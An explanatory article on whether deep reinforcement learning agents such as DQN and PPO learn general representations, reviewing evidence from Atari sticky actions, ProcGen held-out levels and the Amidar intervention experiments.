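# Do deep reinforcement learning agents learn general representations? The evidence, and the tests a claim should pass

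## What a claim of representation learning says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a neural network to compute its choices. Since 2015, such agents have matched and then overtaken skilled people at video games, often using only the image on the screen. A natural explanation is that the agent has worked out what is in the game and what matters about it. Researchers usually say that the agent has learned a representation of its environment, sometimes a general one. This phrase covers several claims, from nearly trivial to very strong, and evidence for a weak claim often doesn't support a stronger one.

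### Reward, value and the deep Q-network

At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, which is a number. In Pong, the Atari version of table tennis, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The agent gains a point when its opponent misses and loses one when it misses. An agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode, which in Pong is one game. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

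The Atari console keeps a small set of facts in memory, such as the height of each paddle, the position of the ball and the score. These facts make up the latent game state, and the console draws every screen from them. The agent receives only the screen, so it has to extract any information about the ball from the pixels.

Reward also comes late. Dozens of joystick moves may separate a good shot from the point it wins, and the agent has to learn which moves contributed to it. Many algorithms handle this by estimating value, the reward the agent can expect from then on. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), like most textbooks, writes the value of taking action a in state s as Q(s, a). Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ. With γ at 0.99, a point 50 steps away counts for about 0.6.

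The deep Q-network (DQN) computes these action values from raw screens. Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in 2013 and presented an extended version in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). The program shrinks the screen, removes the colour and stacks the four most recent images, so that the direction of a moving ball is visible. Layers of small filters respond to local patterns across the stack, a further layer combines their responses, and the network outputs an estimate of Q for each joystick action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a small share of random moves that let it discover alternatives.

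Training pushes these numbers towards consistency with one another. Each step leaves a record of the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′, and the learning rule moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ available next. Over millions of steps the rule carries the value of a point back from the moment of scoring to the moves that led up to it. DQN stores its past steps and trains on random samples from the store. This is experience replay, and Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, report that performance deteriorated severely without it. Nothing in the procedure mentions a ball. If some middle layer comes to make the ball's position explicit, that is a by-product of learning to predict the score.

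Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the other algorithm common in this literature, is a policy-gradient method. Its network outputs a probability for each action, and training raises, in small steps, the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. PPO therefore adjusts the policy directly, whereas DQN derives its policy from learned estimates of each action's value.

### The claim of 2015

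Mnih and colleagues wrote in 2015 that agents in complex settings must turn raw, high-dimensional input (here, thousands of pixel values at once) into efficient representations of their surroundings, and must use these "to generalize past experience to new situations". Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, quote the sentence as a claim about what such agents do, and dispute it. Strictly, the sentence only states a requirement. DQN's scores then seemed to show that it met the requirement, because it could play these games from pixels and doing so was assumed to require such representations.

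The results help explain why this persuaded people. According to Kumaran and Hassabis, one network design with one set of tuning parameters learned 49 different games from the pixels, the list of available actions and the score. It beat earlier machine learning methods on 43 of them. It scored above 75% on more than half the games, on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional human tester's performance is 100%. Nobody had built in features for any particular game, so anything the network had learned about balls and bricks came from training. There are also far too many possible screens for it to have stored an answer for each one. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, DQN even learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball knocked out bricks from behind, which Kumaran and Hassabis called a far-sighted strategy.

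The weak premise is that only such representations could produce such scores. "New situations" is also ambiguous. It can mean a screen with the ball in a slightly unfamiliar place or, in a much more demanding sense, a version of the game with a different opponent. Scores from the game the agent trained on are evidence only about the first kind. Later algorithms reached superhuman scores on all the Atari games, as Blüml and colleagues recount, but researchers mostly kept training and testing in identical environments, so the higher scores did little to settle whether agents had learned such representations.

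### What makes an internal state a representation

In machine learning, "representation" often just means a layer's activations, the numbers its units output for a given input. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes this permissive usage, in which any non-constant function of the data counts as a representation of the data. On that reading, DQN has representations by construction, and half of the 2015 claim becomes trivial. Philosophers and cognitive scientists mean more by the word. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes mental representations as entities inside a system that stand for things, often outside it, and that help explain how the system performs a task.

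Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, distils the philosophical literature into three conditions. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding wrote about language models and offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory, but says practitioners could treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient. The conditions also apply fairly easily to game-playing networks.

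One thing carries information about another when the state of the first changes the probabilities for the second. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the examples of smoke and fire, and of a thermometer and the temperature. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, explains that carrying information isn't enough for representation, because any internal state correlates with many things. In Pong, for example, the program moves the opponent's paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so an activation that correlates with the ball's height correlates nearly as well with the paddle's. Correlation during ordinary play therefore doesn't settle whether the activation represents the ball or the paddle.

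Requiring that the agent use a state reduces the number of states that count as representations, because it ties the state to behaviour that needs explaining. The possibility of error matters for a similar reason. Shea argues that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure, as when someone misperceives the ground and stumbles. Suppose a Pong network's activations take the pattern they normally have for a high ball when the ball is low. The agent moves the paddle up and loses the point because its internal state misrepresents the ball's position. If a state automatically represented whatever caused it, it could never be wrong, so misrepresentation could not explain the lost point.

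*Representation in large language models* (2025) does not adopt the condition about error, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support robust success within a task. In an example from Baker and colleagues, an animal may do well with a state that signals "predator nearby" far too often, since fleeing needlessly does little harm. The disagreement hardly affects the working definition, which is that a representation is an internal state of a network that carries information about something in the environment and that the network uses to choose actions. Any state the network uses in this way can be wrong, even if the definition doesn't require it.

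A bad score does not prove that an agent lacks a representation, however. Baker and colleagues count misuse as a further kind of misrepresentation. Their example is people wearing prism glasses, who reach to one side of an object although their visual system still has good information about where it is. Similarly, an agent that misses the ball may represent its position correctly but respond wrongly.

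### Four claims about the ball

Someone who writes that a Pong agent "has learned to represent the ball" might mean any of the following.

1. **Presence.** The network's activations carry the ball's position. An observer who had only the activations could work out where the ball is.
2. **Use.** Those activations help to determine where the paddle goes. Change them, and the paddle goes somewhere else.
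3. **Generality.** The activations go on tracking the ball, and go on steering the paddle correctly, when the game differs from the one in training: new colours, say, or an opponent that stands still.
4. **Dependence.** The agent plays the changed games well, and it does so because of those activations.

A layer can contain a variable simply because the input does. If the ball is on the screen, the input contains its position, and so will a layer that discards little information. Baker and colleagues similarly observe that signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form that needs much more processing before anything can act on it. Researchers therefore usually test whether a simple decoder, or probe, can read the variable from the activations. If it can, the activations contain the variable in a form that is easy to decode, but the network may not use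 it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations may hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

Neuroscience has examples of brain signals that animals use and of signals that they apparently don't. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which interfering with the middle temporal area of a monkey's brain changed its judgements about the direction of moving dots, which is good evidence that the animal uses the signal there. Shea cites a contrary case in the lateral intraparietal area. Researchers had widely assumed that a signal there was important, until an experiment knocked it out with drugs and behaviour stayed the same.

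Harding expresses the idea of use as a counterfactual by asking whether performance would get worse if an activation pattern carried less information about one property but was otherwise unchanged. Changing only that information is difficult. The activations that carry the ball's height may also carry the height of the agent's own paddle, and an experimenter who damages both won't know which loss made the agent fail.

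Testing whether a representation is general requires deciding how much a new situation must differ from those in training. Shea, discussing what makes an outcome robust, argues that a mechanism tuned to 20°C is still responding to the same type of input at 19.5°C, because the difference is within its tolerance. By that standard, a ball two pixels higher than any in training doesn't test generality, but an opponent that has stopped following the ball does, because it breaks a regularity the agent may have relied on. No representation survives every change, so a claim of generality means little without a stated range of changes.

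Changing an agent's inputs and observing its behaviour can also provide evidence about which information it uses. Baker and colleagues describe studies in which frogs reportedly went on catching prey as usual when cardboard cutouts with the general shape and movement of worms replaced the worms. This suggests that the frogs rely only on features the cutouts and worms share. Baker and colleagues caution that the inference fails if the animal falls back on a different mechanism when the stimulus is unnatural. The same caution applies to agents tested on altered video games.

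Dependence is a stronger claim than generality because an agent can play well in a changed game for other reasons. Against an opponent that never moves, an agent might win most of its points by repeating one shot that happens to work, with little contribution from activations that still track the ball. An agent may also keep track of the ball under new colours but lose because it can no longer find its own paddle. The sentence from 2015 describes agents that *use* representations *to generalise*, which amounts to a claim of dependence, but the scores offered in its support came from unchanged games.

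### Other ways to play well

An agent's score summarises what it does with the screens it encounters. Shea notes that a system's mapping from inputs to outputs does not determine its internal process. A look-up table could produce the mapping, and usually so could several different algorithms. Three alternatives to a general representation come up often for game-playing agents.

The crudest way to score well without a general representation is to memorise a route. An Atari game that starts from the same point unfolds in the same way under the same joystick moves, so an agent could in principle score well by repeating a sequence that once worked, making almost no use of the screen. To counter this, Mnih and colleagues started their 30 test episodes from varied initial conditions, and the protocol that Blüml and colleagues follow repeats the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the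 time. Such randomness defeats a fixed sequence, but it is much less effective against an agent that has learned a route together with the usual small corrections.

Shortcuts are harder to detect, because the agent does respond sensibly to the screen. A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the right action during training but doesn't make it right. The standard example is the opponent's paddle in Pong. Blüml and colleagues report that agents use it to judge where the ball is, and play worse when it stops moving with the ball. Such an agent may satisfy the conditions for representation quite well, but it represents the opponent's paddle, and an observer who thinks it represents the ball is mistaken.

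The last alternative is a large collection of local rules. One rule might amount to "if the ball is in this patch of the screen and the paddle is in that one, press up", and a few thousand such rules could cover nearly everything that happens in ordinary play. The agent would appear to understand the game, even though no single internal state tracked the ball across the whole court. It would also cope with varied starts and random noise, as long as these led to familiar patches. This alternative is probably the hardest of the three to rule out, partly because the boundary is blurred. As local rules become broader and share more of their computation, they gradually become a general representation.

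Shea's account suggests a way to tell a shared representation from a set of local rules. If many computations use the same representation, an error in it should affect all of them, in ways that fit what the representation wrongly indicates. For example, if an experimenter shifted a shared ball-position state upwards, the paddle should go too high wherever the ball was on the court. Damage to a local rule should worsen play only in the part of the court that rule covers.

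## Scores on training and held-out levels

A score supports the claim that an agent has a general representation only if an agent without one would probably have scored worse. To make memorising harder, researchers have added randomness to Atari games and, in other environments, tested agents on levels they weren't trained on. An agent that relies on shortcuts can still score well under either measure.

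### Deterministic games and sticky actions

The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness. In *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain that programmers who wanted unpredictable events had to write the starting value of their random-number generator into the cartridge. The generator ran from the title screen onwards, so each game differed depending on how long the person took to start playing. A program's start time has no such variation, so a fixed sequence of moves could succeed repeatedly in the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for running these games in research.

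*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed how far an algorithm could get by exploiting this. Its algorithm, the Brute, records the sequences of moves it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. It treats each history of play as unique, so nothing it learns on one screen carries over to a similar screen. It still outscored DQN in Asterix (6,909 to 3,501) and Space Invaders (1,432 to 673), though DQN was well ahead in the other three games tested. In an earlier comparison under different rules, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the day in 45 of 55 games.

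Machado and colleagues recommend repeating the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time, a method known as sticky actions. Hausknecht and Stone had already compared this kind of randomness with two others across 61 games. They tested a memorising agent, which had evolved in fully deterministic games, and another that had evolved with occasional random moves. Of the three kinds of randomness, repeated actions hurt the memorising agent most and the other agent least. Random pauses at the start of a game were less suitable because they hurt both agents. Machado and colleagues also point out that everything after the pause is still deterministic, so algorithms like the Brute continue to do well.

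Under sticky actions the Brute's score fell to 308 in Asterix and 148 in Space Invaders, while DQN's changed much less, to 3,123 and 687. DQN was evidently not replaying a fixed sequence of actions. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for deep reinforcement learning research, turns sticky actions on by default, and recent work such as *ARROW* (2026) still uses them.

However, they do not detect every kind of memorising. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in small grid mazes, where the maximum return was 2.1. A program generated each maze from a number, called a seed, so the agents could be tested on mazes they had not trained on. After training on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes, the best agents all reached the maximum on their training mazes, but their scores on new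 mazes differed widely. On new mazes of the simplest type, the top three agents with convolutional networks averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

Sticky actions also did little to reveal the overfitting. When Zhang and colleagues put the overfitted agents back in their training mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions or both, the returns stayed high. A repeated move shifts the agent only slightly from where it would have been, and the networks coped with such shifts without special training. In a harsher experiment, each object in a training maze had a 50% chance of having its reward reversed for good in that maze, so its appearance no longer indicated whether it was good or bad. Agents still averaged about 2.0 on 1,000 such training mazes, which they could only do by memorising them, but about −0.1 on new ones.

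Sticky actions are also only one kind of randomness. In *STORI*, Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) added several other kinds to Atari games, including a Breakout ball that sometimes bounces off a brick without breaking it. They warn that an agent robust to sticky actions is not necessarily robust to the other kinds.

A high score may not show that the layers processing the image have learned anything. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) describes agents whose three convolutional layers kept their random starting weights while the later layers trained. All five Pong agents finished between +16 and +20, in a game where 21 is a perfect score. In Breakout, without sticky actions, three such agents scored 221, 303 and 351, against 388 for an agent that trained normally. However, the Pong agents needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as a normal agent to reach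 an average score of zero. Random filters still pass on information about the ball, and the later layers may have learned to extract it, so these agents may well have had a representation of the ball even though their convolutional layers had learned nothing.

### How much a score should change a belief

A small calculation makes the weakness of scores concrete. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. Suppose an observer considers only two explanations of an agent's play, a general representation and a memorised route, and thinks them equally likely. By Bayes' rule, each new result multiplies the odds between them:

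new odds = old odds × P(result if general representation) / P(result if memorised route).

The agent now gets a high score in its training game. An agent with a general representation would get such a score with probability 0.95, and one with a memorised route with probability 0.90. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so the observer's belief in a general representation rises from 0.50 to about 0.51. A better score would add little evidence if both kinds of agent could get it. Even if a general representation guaranteed the high score, the observer's belief would rise only to about 0.53.

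The observer then starts the agent from an altered state that its usual play never reaches. Suppose an agent with a general representation passes this second test with probability 0.8, and one with a memorised route passes with probability 0.1. If the agent passes, the odds that it has a general representation grow eightfold, and the observer's belief that it does rises to about 0.89. If it fails, that belief falls to about 0.19. Either result is informative because the two kinds of agent have such different chances of passing.

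The calculation assumes that, under either explanation, the score does not affect the chance of passing the second test. It also leaves out the possibility that the agent relies on a shortcut. If the altered state puts the ball in a new place in Pong but the opponent's paddle still follows it, an agent that relies on the paddle will probably pass too. Passing would then be evidence against a memorised route but would not help decide between a general representation and the shortcut.

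### CoinRun and ProcGen

Held-out levels are a practical way to test whether an agent has memorised its training levels. The experimenter trains the agent on some levels of a game, tests it on others and reports the generalisation gap, which is the return on training levels minus the return on held-out ones. This takes more levels than people can easily design by hand, so a program generates them.

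*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, for this purpose. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. The only reward comes from collecting the coin. The program builds each level from a seed and draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always gives the same level, and there are about four billion seeds.

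The experiment compared training sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, plus an unlimited set in which almost every episode used a new level. Each agent trained with PPO for 256 million steps. With 100 training levels, agents using DQN's network architecture solved 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. They solved 90% and 78% with 4,000 training levels, and 89% and 88% with 16,000. A deeper network, IMPALA-CNN, did no better than DQN's with 100 training levels. With 4,000, it solved 98% of training levels and 96% of new ones, and with 16,000 the gap between training and new levels almost disappeared.

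The number of levels needed varied widely with the network and the game. In a maze game from the same paper, agents with IMPALA-CNN and a memory component solved 99% of their 16,000 training mazes but only 87% of new ones, and the gap closed with around 128,000 training mazes. In CoinRun, some methods narrowed the gap without adding levels. Random actions during training helped more than standard techniques such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Randomness may therefore help an agent generalise, although the maze experiments of Zhang and colleagues showed that it is a poor test of whether an agent has generalised.

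*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced ProcGen, a set of 16 games, the first of which was CoinRun. In each game, a generator controls features such as the layout, the graphics, and where and when objects appear. Agents strongly overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and held-out scores. The usual test requires less computing time, with 500 training levels, or 200 in the easy versions. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses this test, training agents on the first 200 levels and testing them on later ones.

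Cobbe and colleagues also used ProcGen to imitate the conditions of Atari research. Agents played the levels in a fixed order, moving on after each success and returning to the start after a failure. In most games they became competent on the first several levels, but a test with the levels in shuffled order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

### The random policy and the rule for choosing actions

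An agent can have a small gap because it plays well on both sets of levels or because it plays badly on both, as Cobbe and colleagues noticed in some of their games. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) therefore compares trained agents with a random policy, which picks each of ProcGen's 15 actions with equal probability, on the same levels. For each of eight games in their easy versions, Keshari trained six networks (three runs of each of two designs) with PPO for 8 million steps on 200 levels, then tested them on 100 held-out levels.

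The study also compares two ways of choosing actions at test time. The program can sample an action using the probabilities from PPO's network, as it does in training, or always take the most probable one. If one action has nearly all the probability, the two rules give almost the same behaviour. Otherwise they are different policies computed by the same network. The table gives Keshari's average returns on held-out levels, with the generalisation gap for sampled actions in the last column.

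| Game | Random policy | Sampled actions | Most probable actions | Gap (sampled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

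In Miner, where a robot digs through dirt to collect diamonds, the networks scored about five times as much as random play when they sampled actions from their policy. When they always took their most probable action, they did worse than random play in all six runs. A researcher who tested only that way would conclude that the networks had learned nothing useful. In FruitBot, however, always taking the most probable action was better than sampling in all six runs.

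Keshari suggests that a network with no strong preference between actions can get stuck if it always takes the most probable one, because it may keep repeating a move that fails, whereas random play would eventually escape. Another possible explanation is that several of the 15 actions do the same thing. In Miner, for example, three actions move the robot left, so the probability of going left may be split three ways and the agent may choose a move that is less likely overall. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. Returns in Miner and Heist stayed below those of random play, which favours the first explanation without proving it.

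Heist shows why scores should be compared with random play. The player has to find keys, open locks and reach a gem, for a reward of 10 or nothing. On held-out levels the sampled policy succeeded about 29% of the time and random play about 32%, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. In Miner the agents did beat random play on held-out levels, but the gap between training and held-out scores was almost the same in both games, at 1.54 in Heist and 1.55 in Miner. The gap alone would suggest that the agents generalised equally well in both.

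Keshari also trained agents on Heist for 25 million steps, with more copies of the game running in parallel. Their return on the 200 training levels rose to 6.94, about twice that of random play, but on held-out levels they did no better than random play, scoring 3.00 against 3.15.

CoinRun's gap of 0.02 also needs careful interpretation. It was close to zero largely because Keshari's agents had not learned to play the game well on any levels. They averaged 5.72 out of 10. The makers of ProcGen had trained agents that could not see the screen, to find out what score was trivially achievable, and those agents averaged 5.

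These choices are seldom explicit in research code. Keshari examined twelve published ProcGen codebases, eleven of which test on held-out levels. All eleven sample their policy-gradient agents' actions, but in nine the test code has no explicit rule for selecting actions. Six report a running average collected during training, which mixes results from successive versions of the policy. The audit does not show that any published result is wrong, and these codebases treat training and held-out levels alike, so their gaps are at least consistent. But a reader who sees only a gap often cannot tell which policy it describes or how that policy compares with chance.

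The agents in this study were weak, which limits how far its results apply to ProcGen research in general. Standard training on the easy versions lasts 25 million steps, and these agents had about a third of that in most games. They averaged 0.19 on held-out levels, on a scale where 0 is roughly a blind agent's score and 1 is close to the best possible. Six runs per game were also too few to establish whether the sampled policies in BigFish and BossFight beat random play. The two rules for choosing actions should differ less for agents that have trained long enough to clearly favour one action, as the StarPilot results suggest. Strong agents' scores also need a reference score for comparison, and a blind agent's is usually harder for them to beat than that of random play.

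### What levels from one generator have in common

An agent that plays well on both training and held-out levels, scoring far above random and blind play, has not simply memorised its training levels. The best CoinRun agents of 2018 met this standard, solving about 98% of levels they had never seen. To do so, they had to respond correctly to obstacles in new arrangements. This is good evidence that they had learned something general about obstacles, within the range of arrangements the generator produces.

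CoinRun's generator varies the obstacles but always puts the coin at the far right, so an agent that heads right and avoids obstacles will collect it without using any information about where it is. Such an agent would have no generalisation gap, so a good score on held-out levels is not evidence that an agent has learned anything about the coin. Later experiments found CoinRun agents that had learned to go right. More training levels would not expose the shortcut, because it works on every level from that generator. To find out whether an agent uses the coin's position, an experimenter has to put the coin somewhere else.

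## Controlled changes to the game state: the Amidar experiments

Atari games have no controls for moving an object or removing an enemy, so testing an agent on altered states requires a special version of the game. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced one called Intervenidar for the game Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of lines and earns reward for filling in each line segment by crossing it for the first time. Five enemies also move along the grid, and touching one ends the episode. Intervenidar closely reproduces the original game but lets the experimenter change the latent game state directly.

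In one example, a trained agent started from its usual position with a single segment already filled in. This made the game slightly easier because the agent had one fewer segment to cross, yet it collected only about a tenth of its usual reward. Earlier work had shown that tiny, carefully computed changes to pixels can mislead a network. This experiment changed the game itself, and nobody had picked the segment to make the agent fail.

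### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Machine learning researchers usually test generalisation by holding back some of the data. Witty and colleagues argue that this works poorly in reinforcement learning, because the agent's own policy determines which data it collects. An agent that always takes the same route could do well on held-back samples from that route and fail everywhere else. They therefore ignore the training data and classify states by how the trained agent could end up in them.

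On-policy states are those the trained agent reaches by following its own policy π from the usual start. Off-policy states are those it does not reach but some other policy would. Unreachable states are valid under the rules of the game, but no policy reaches them. In each case, "reaches" means with a probability above a small threshold α. A screen of random pixels does not count as an unreachable state, because the rules do not define what would happen next.

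The definitions of generalisation use three quantities for each state s. The network's estimate of the return still to come is v̂(s). The return the agent actually goes on to collect, on average, is v_π(s), and the return the best possible policy would collect is v\*(s). The symbols q̂, q_π and q\* stand for the same quantities when the agent first takes a given action a. With δ and β as small tolerances, an agent has

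- high repetition performance if |v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ and v\*(s) − v_π(s) < β in every on-policy state;
- high interpolation performance if |q̂(s, a) − q_π(s, a)| < δ and q\*(s, a) − q_π(s, a) < β for every action in every off-policy state;
- high extrapolation performance if |q̂(s, a) − q_π(s, a)| < δ and q\*(s, a) − q_π(s, a) < β for every action in every unreachable state.

In words, the agent must estimate its future reward accurately, and its play must be close to the best possible. An ordinary score in the training game measures only the quality of play, and only under repetition. An agent can also play well with inaccurate estimates, since a network that overestimates every action by the same amount still picks the right one. PPO does not use value estimates to choose its actions, so the accuracy condition suits DQN and similar methods better.

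A small gridworld shows why Witty and colleagues include unreachable states. The agent starts from a fixed cell, earns a reward of 1 at the goal, and at each step moves one column to the right, either straight or diagonally. It can never get to the upper left corner, although a player who started there could still reach the goal. The agent keeps its value estimates in a lookup table, with one entry for each combination of cell and action. With enough exploration, it visits every reachable cell many times, and their entries converge on the correct values. It then satisfies the definitions of repetition and interpolation, however small the tolerances. But a table cannot apply what it stores about one cell to a similar cell, so its entries for the upper left corner never improve. Most people would say this agent does not generalise, but only the extrapolation definition excludes it. Weltevrede,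 Spaan and colleagues later argued similarly in *Explore-Go* (2024) that a policy completely overfitted to the reachable states would still "generalise" perfectly to any test that starts in one of them.

The argument has less force in larger games. Each of Amidar's 88 segments is either filled or unfilled, which allows up to 2⁸⁸ patterns, or about 3 × 10²⁶, before counting the positions of the player and the enemies. An agent can visit only a tiny fraction of these during training, so one that played well from a broad sample of off-policy states would need more than a memorized action for each state it had seen. Unreachable states still have a practical advantage, because they are certain to be new to the agent. An outside evaluator often has no record of an agent's training and so cannot tell whether it has already met a particular off-policy state.

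### Making the test states

The main agent used an improved form of DQN. Its network estimates the value of a state separately from the merits of each action, its learning rule corrects for DQN's tendency to overestimate values, and it replays steps with large prediction errors more often. The agent trained for about 50 million actions, until its return levelled off. Every training episode began from the same position, and the enemies followed a fixed timetable copied from the original game.

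Witty and colleagues produced off-policy states in three ways. In human starts, four people played 30 games each, and the agent took over partway through 75 of the longer games. In agent swaps, a differently trained agent played the opening. In the third method, the agent followed its own policy and then made 10 or 20 random moves. The interruption came after 100, 200 or more steps, up to 900.

A person's game differs from the agent's in many ways at once, so if the agent fails after taking over, it is hard to tell which difference caused the failure. So to create unreachable states, Witty and colleagues changed one feature of the board before play began. They also trained a benchmark agent under each kind of change to find out how well an agent of this type could do with that change. The table gives each benchmark agent's average return as a percentage of the main agent's return on the ordinary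 board.

| Change to the board | Return of the agent trained with that change |
|---|---|
| Add one vertical segment in a random place | 94% |
| Start the player on a random free tile, away from enemies | 90% |
| Fill between one and four segments | 77% |
| Shift one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove between one and four enemies | 14% |

The Amidar experiments measured the total reward the agent earned from each test state and the value estimate error, v̂(s) − v_π(s), which is positive when the network's estimate is too high. Reward alone can mislead because in some states no policy could earn anything. An agent that scores zero from such a state has not failed, and a value estimate near zero would be correct.

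### Results on the altered boards

The fully trained agent did worst when the experimenters filled segments or moved the player's starting position. It mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had crossed a single segment. Filling four segments removes less than 5% of the opportunities for reward, too few to explain the poor performance. The benchmark agents reached 77% and 90% of the usual return on these boards, so the boards were not too hard for this kind of network.

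On the ordinary board, the network's value estimates were accurate, with small errors spread evenly around zero. In off-policy and unreachable states they were always too high, despite the learning rule's correction for overestimation. Across the experiments, larger errors went with lower rewards. Witty and colleagues infer that the agent's ability to choose good actions is related to its ability to judge a state's value. But the link between error and reward is partly arithmetic, because the error is the estimate minus the actual return and so grows if the return collapses and the estimate doesn't change. The more informative finding is that the estimates did not fall far enough to match the actual returns.

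Witty and colleagues also recorded the activations of the network's last layer and measured how far those for each test state were from those for the training states. The distances were large for the boards with filled segments or a new starting position, where the agent did worst, so the network was evidently responding to these changes. A general representation should have placed these boards near familiar ones that call for the same moves. But a distance in the last layer combines everything the network responds to, so it cannot show whether the network still tracked the player's position and failed only in how it later used that information.

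Most changes to training had modest effects. Stopping training earlier slightly improved performance on the altered boards but lowered the score on the ordinary one. Smaller networks helped somewhat, particularly when Witty and colleagues halved the fully connected layers, which come after the convolutional layers that process the image. Starting every training episode with 50 random actions had a much larger effect. The agent trained this way earned nearly double the main agent's reward from human starts and on all the kinds of altered board. When an enemy had shifted along its path, the agent's reward came close to that of the benchmark agent trained on exactly that change.

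Witty and colleagues tested whether better generalisation came from better image processing by freezing each agent's convolutional layers and retraining the rest for 25 million steps. They retrained the agents on a version of the game in which enemies moved according to the local layout of the track instead of a timetable. The agents that had trained with random openings generalised best on the altered boards, but they did not show a matching advantage after retraining. Witty and colleagues contrast this with computer vision, where representations that generalise well also transfer well to new tasks.

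The mismatch may have arisen because the random openings improved the later layers, which the retraining replaced. Retraining may also be an insensitive test of the convolutional layers, because later layers can compensate for poor convolutional layers. Norton's agents, for example, learned to play Pong well on top of random filters. In either case, the doubled reward is not evidence of a better visual representation.

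### What the failures support

The Amidar results count against the claim that this agent had a general representation that guided its actions, but they do not show which part of the claim is false. The network may have lost track of the player on an altered board, or it may have kept track and assigned the wrong values to the available moves. Either failure would leave the agent standing still. Telling these apart requires measurements inside the network that are more specific than distance.

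The result for removed enemies deserves little weight. Removing enemies should make the game easier, yet the benchmark agent trained under that condition reached only 14% of the usual return. Whatever the cause, the benchmark does not establish that an agent of this type can learn to play such boards well, so the main agent's performance on them is little evidence about its ability to generalise. This objection does not apply to the filled segments and the random starts, where the benchmark agents did well and the main agent's performance collapsed.

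All the evidence comes from one game and one family of agents. Two later tools, Toybox and HackAtari, make similar changes possible in other games. The 2018 abstract already limited its conclusion to deep Q-networks (DQNs). The abstract of the journal version, *Measuring and characterizing generalization in deep reinforcement learning* (2021), states explicitly that the analysis focuses on DQNs, which it credits with starting the modern era of deep reinforcement learning. It keeps the conclusion that claims of representation learning cannot be supported without more experiments and analysis. A short 2018 workshop paper, *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had urged the same caution about "claims of generalization".

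### Training from one fixed start

Because every training game began from the same state, the player's position, the filled segments and the enemies' positions changed together in much the same order each time. The agent had little opportunity to learn which of them mattered. Perhaps the experiments show only that agents trained on narrow data generalize poorly, and a deep network with broader experience would have learned a general representation. The success of the random openings supports this interpretation.

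One reply is that reinforcement learning tends to narrow its own data. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, show this in a small maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that shows which of two goals will give a reward. It learns to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Its position then reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward. If a patch of ice then pushes the agent onto the other path, it can no longer choose the correct goal. The signal varied from episode to episode throughout training, but the agent's own policy created a correlation between position and signal. Suau and colleagues call this effect policy confounding.

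They define the effect by comparing what follows when the agent arrives somewhere by its own policy with what follows when an experimenter puts it there. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the agent's representation retains, here its position alone. The policy confounds the representation if, for example,

R(Φ(s), a) ≠ R(do(Φ(s)), a),

where R is the reward and "do" means that the experimenter sets the position directly. An agent that walks to the green goal by its own policy always earns +1. An agent placed there earns +1 or −1, depending on a signal that its representation has dropped. Suau and colleagues prove that a representation adequate for the states one policy visits may need fewer variables than one adequate everywhere. A network that discards the signal has therefore not made an error by the standard of its training data.

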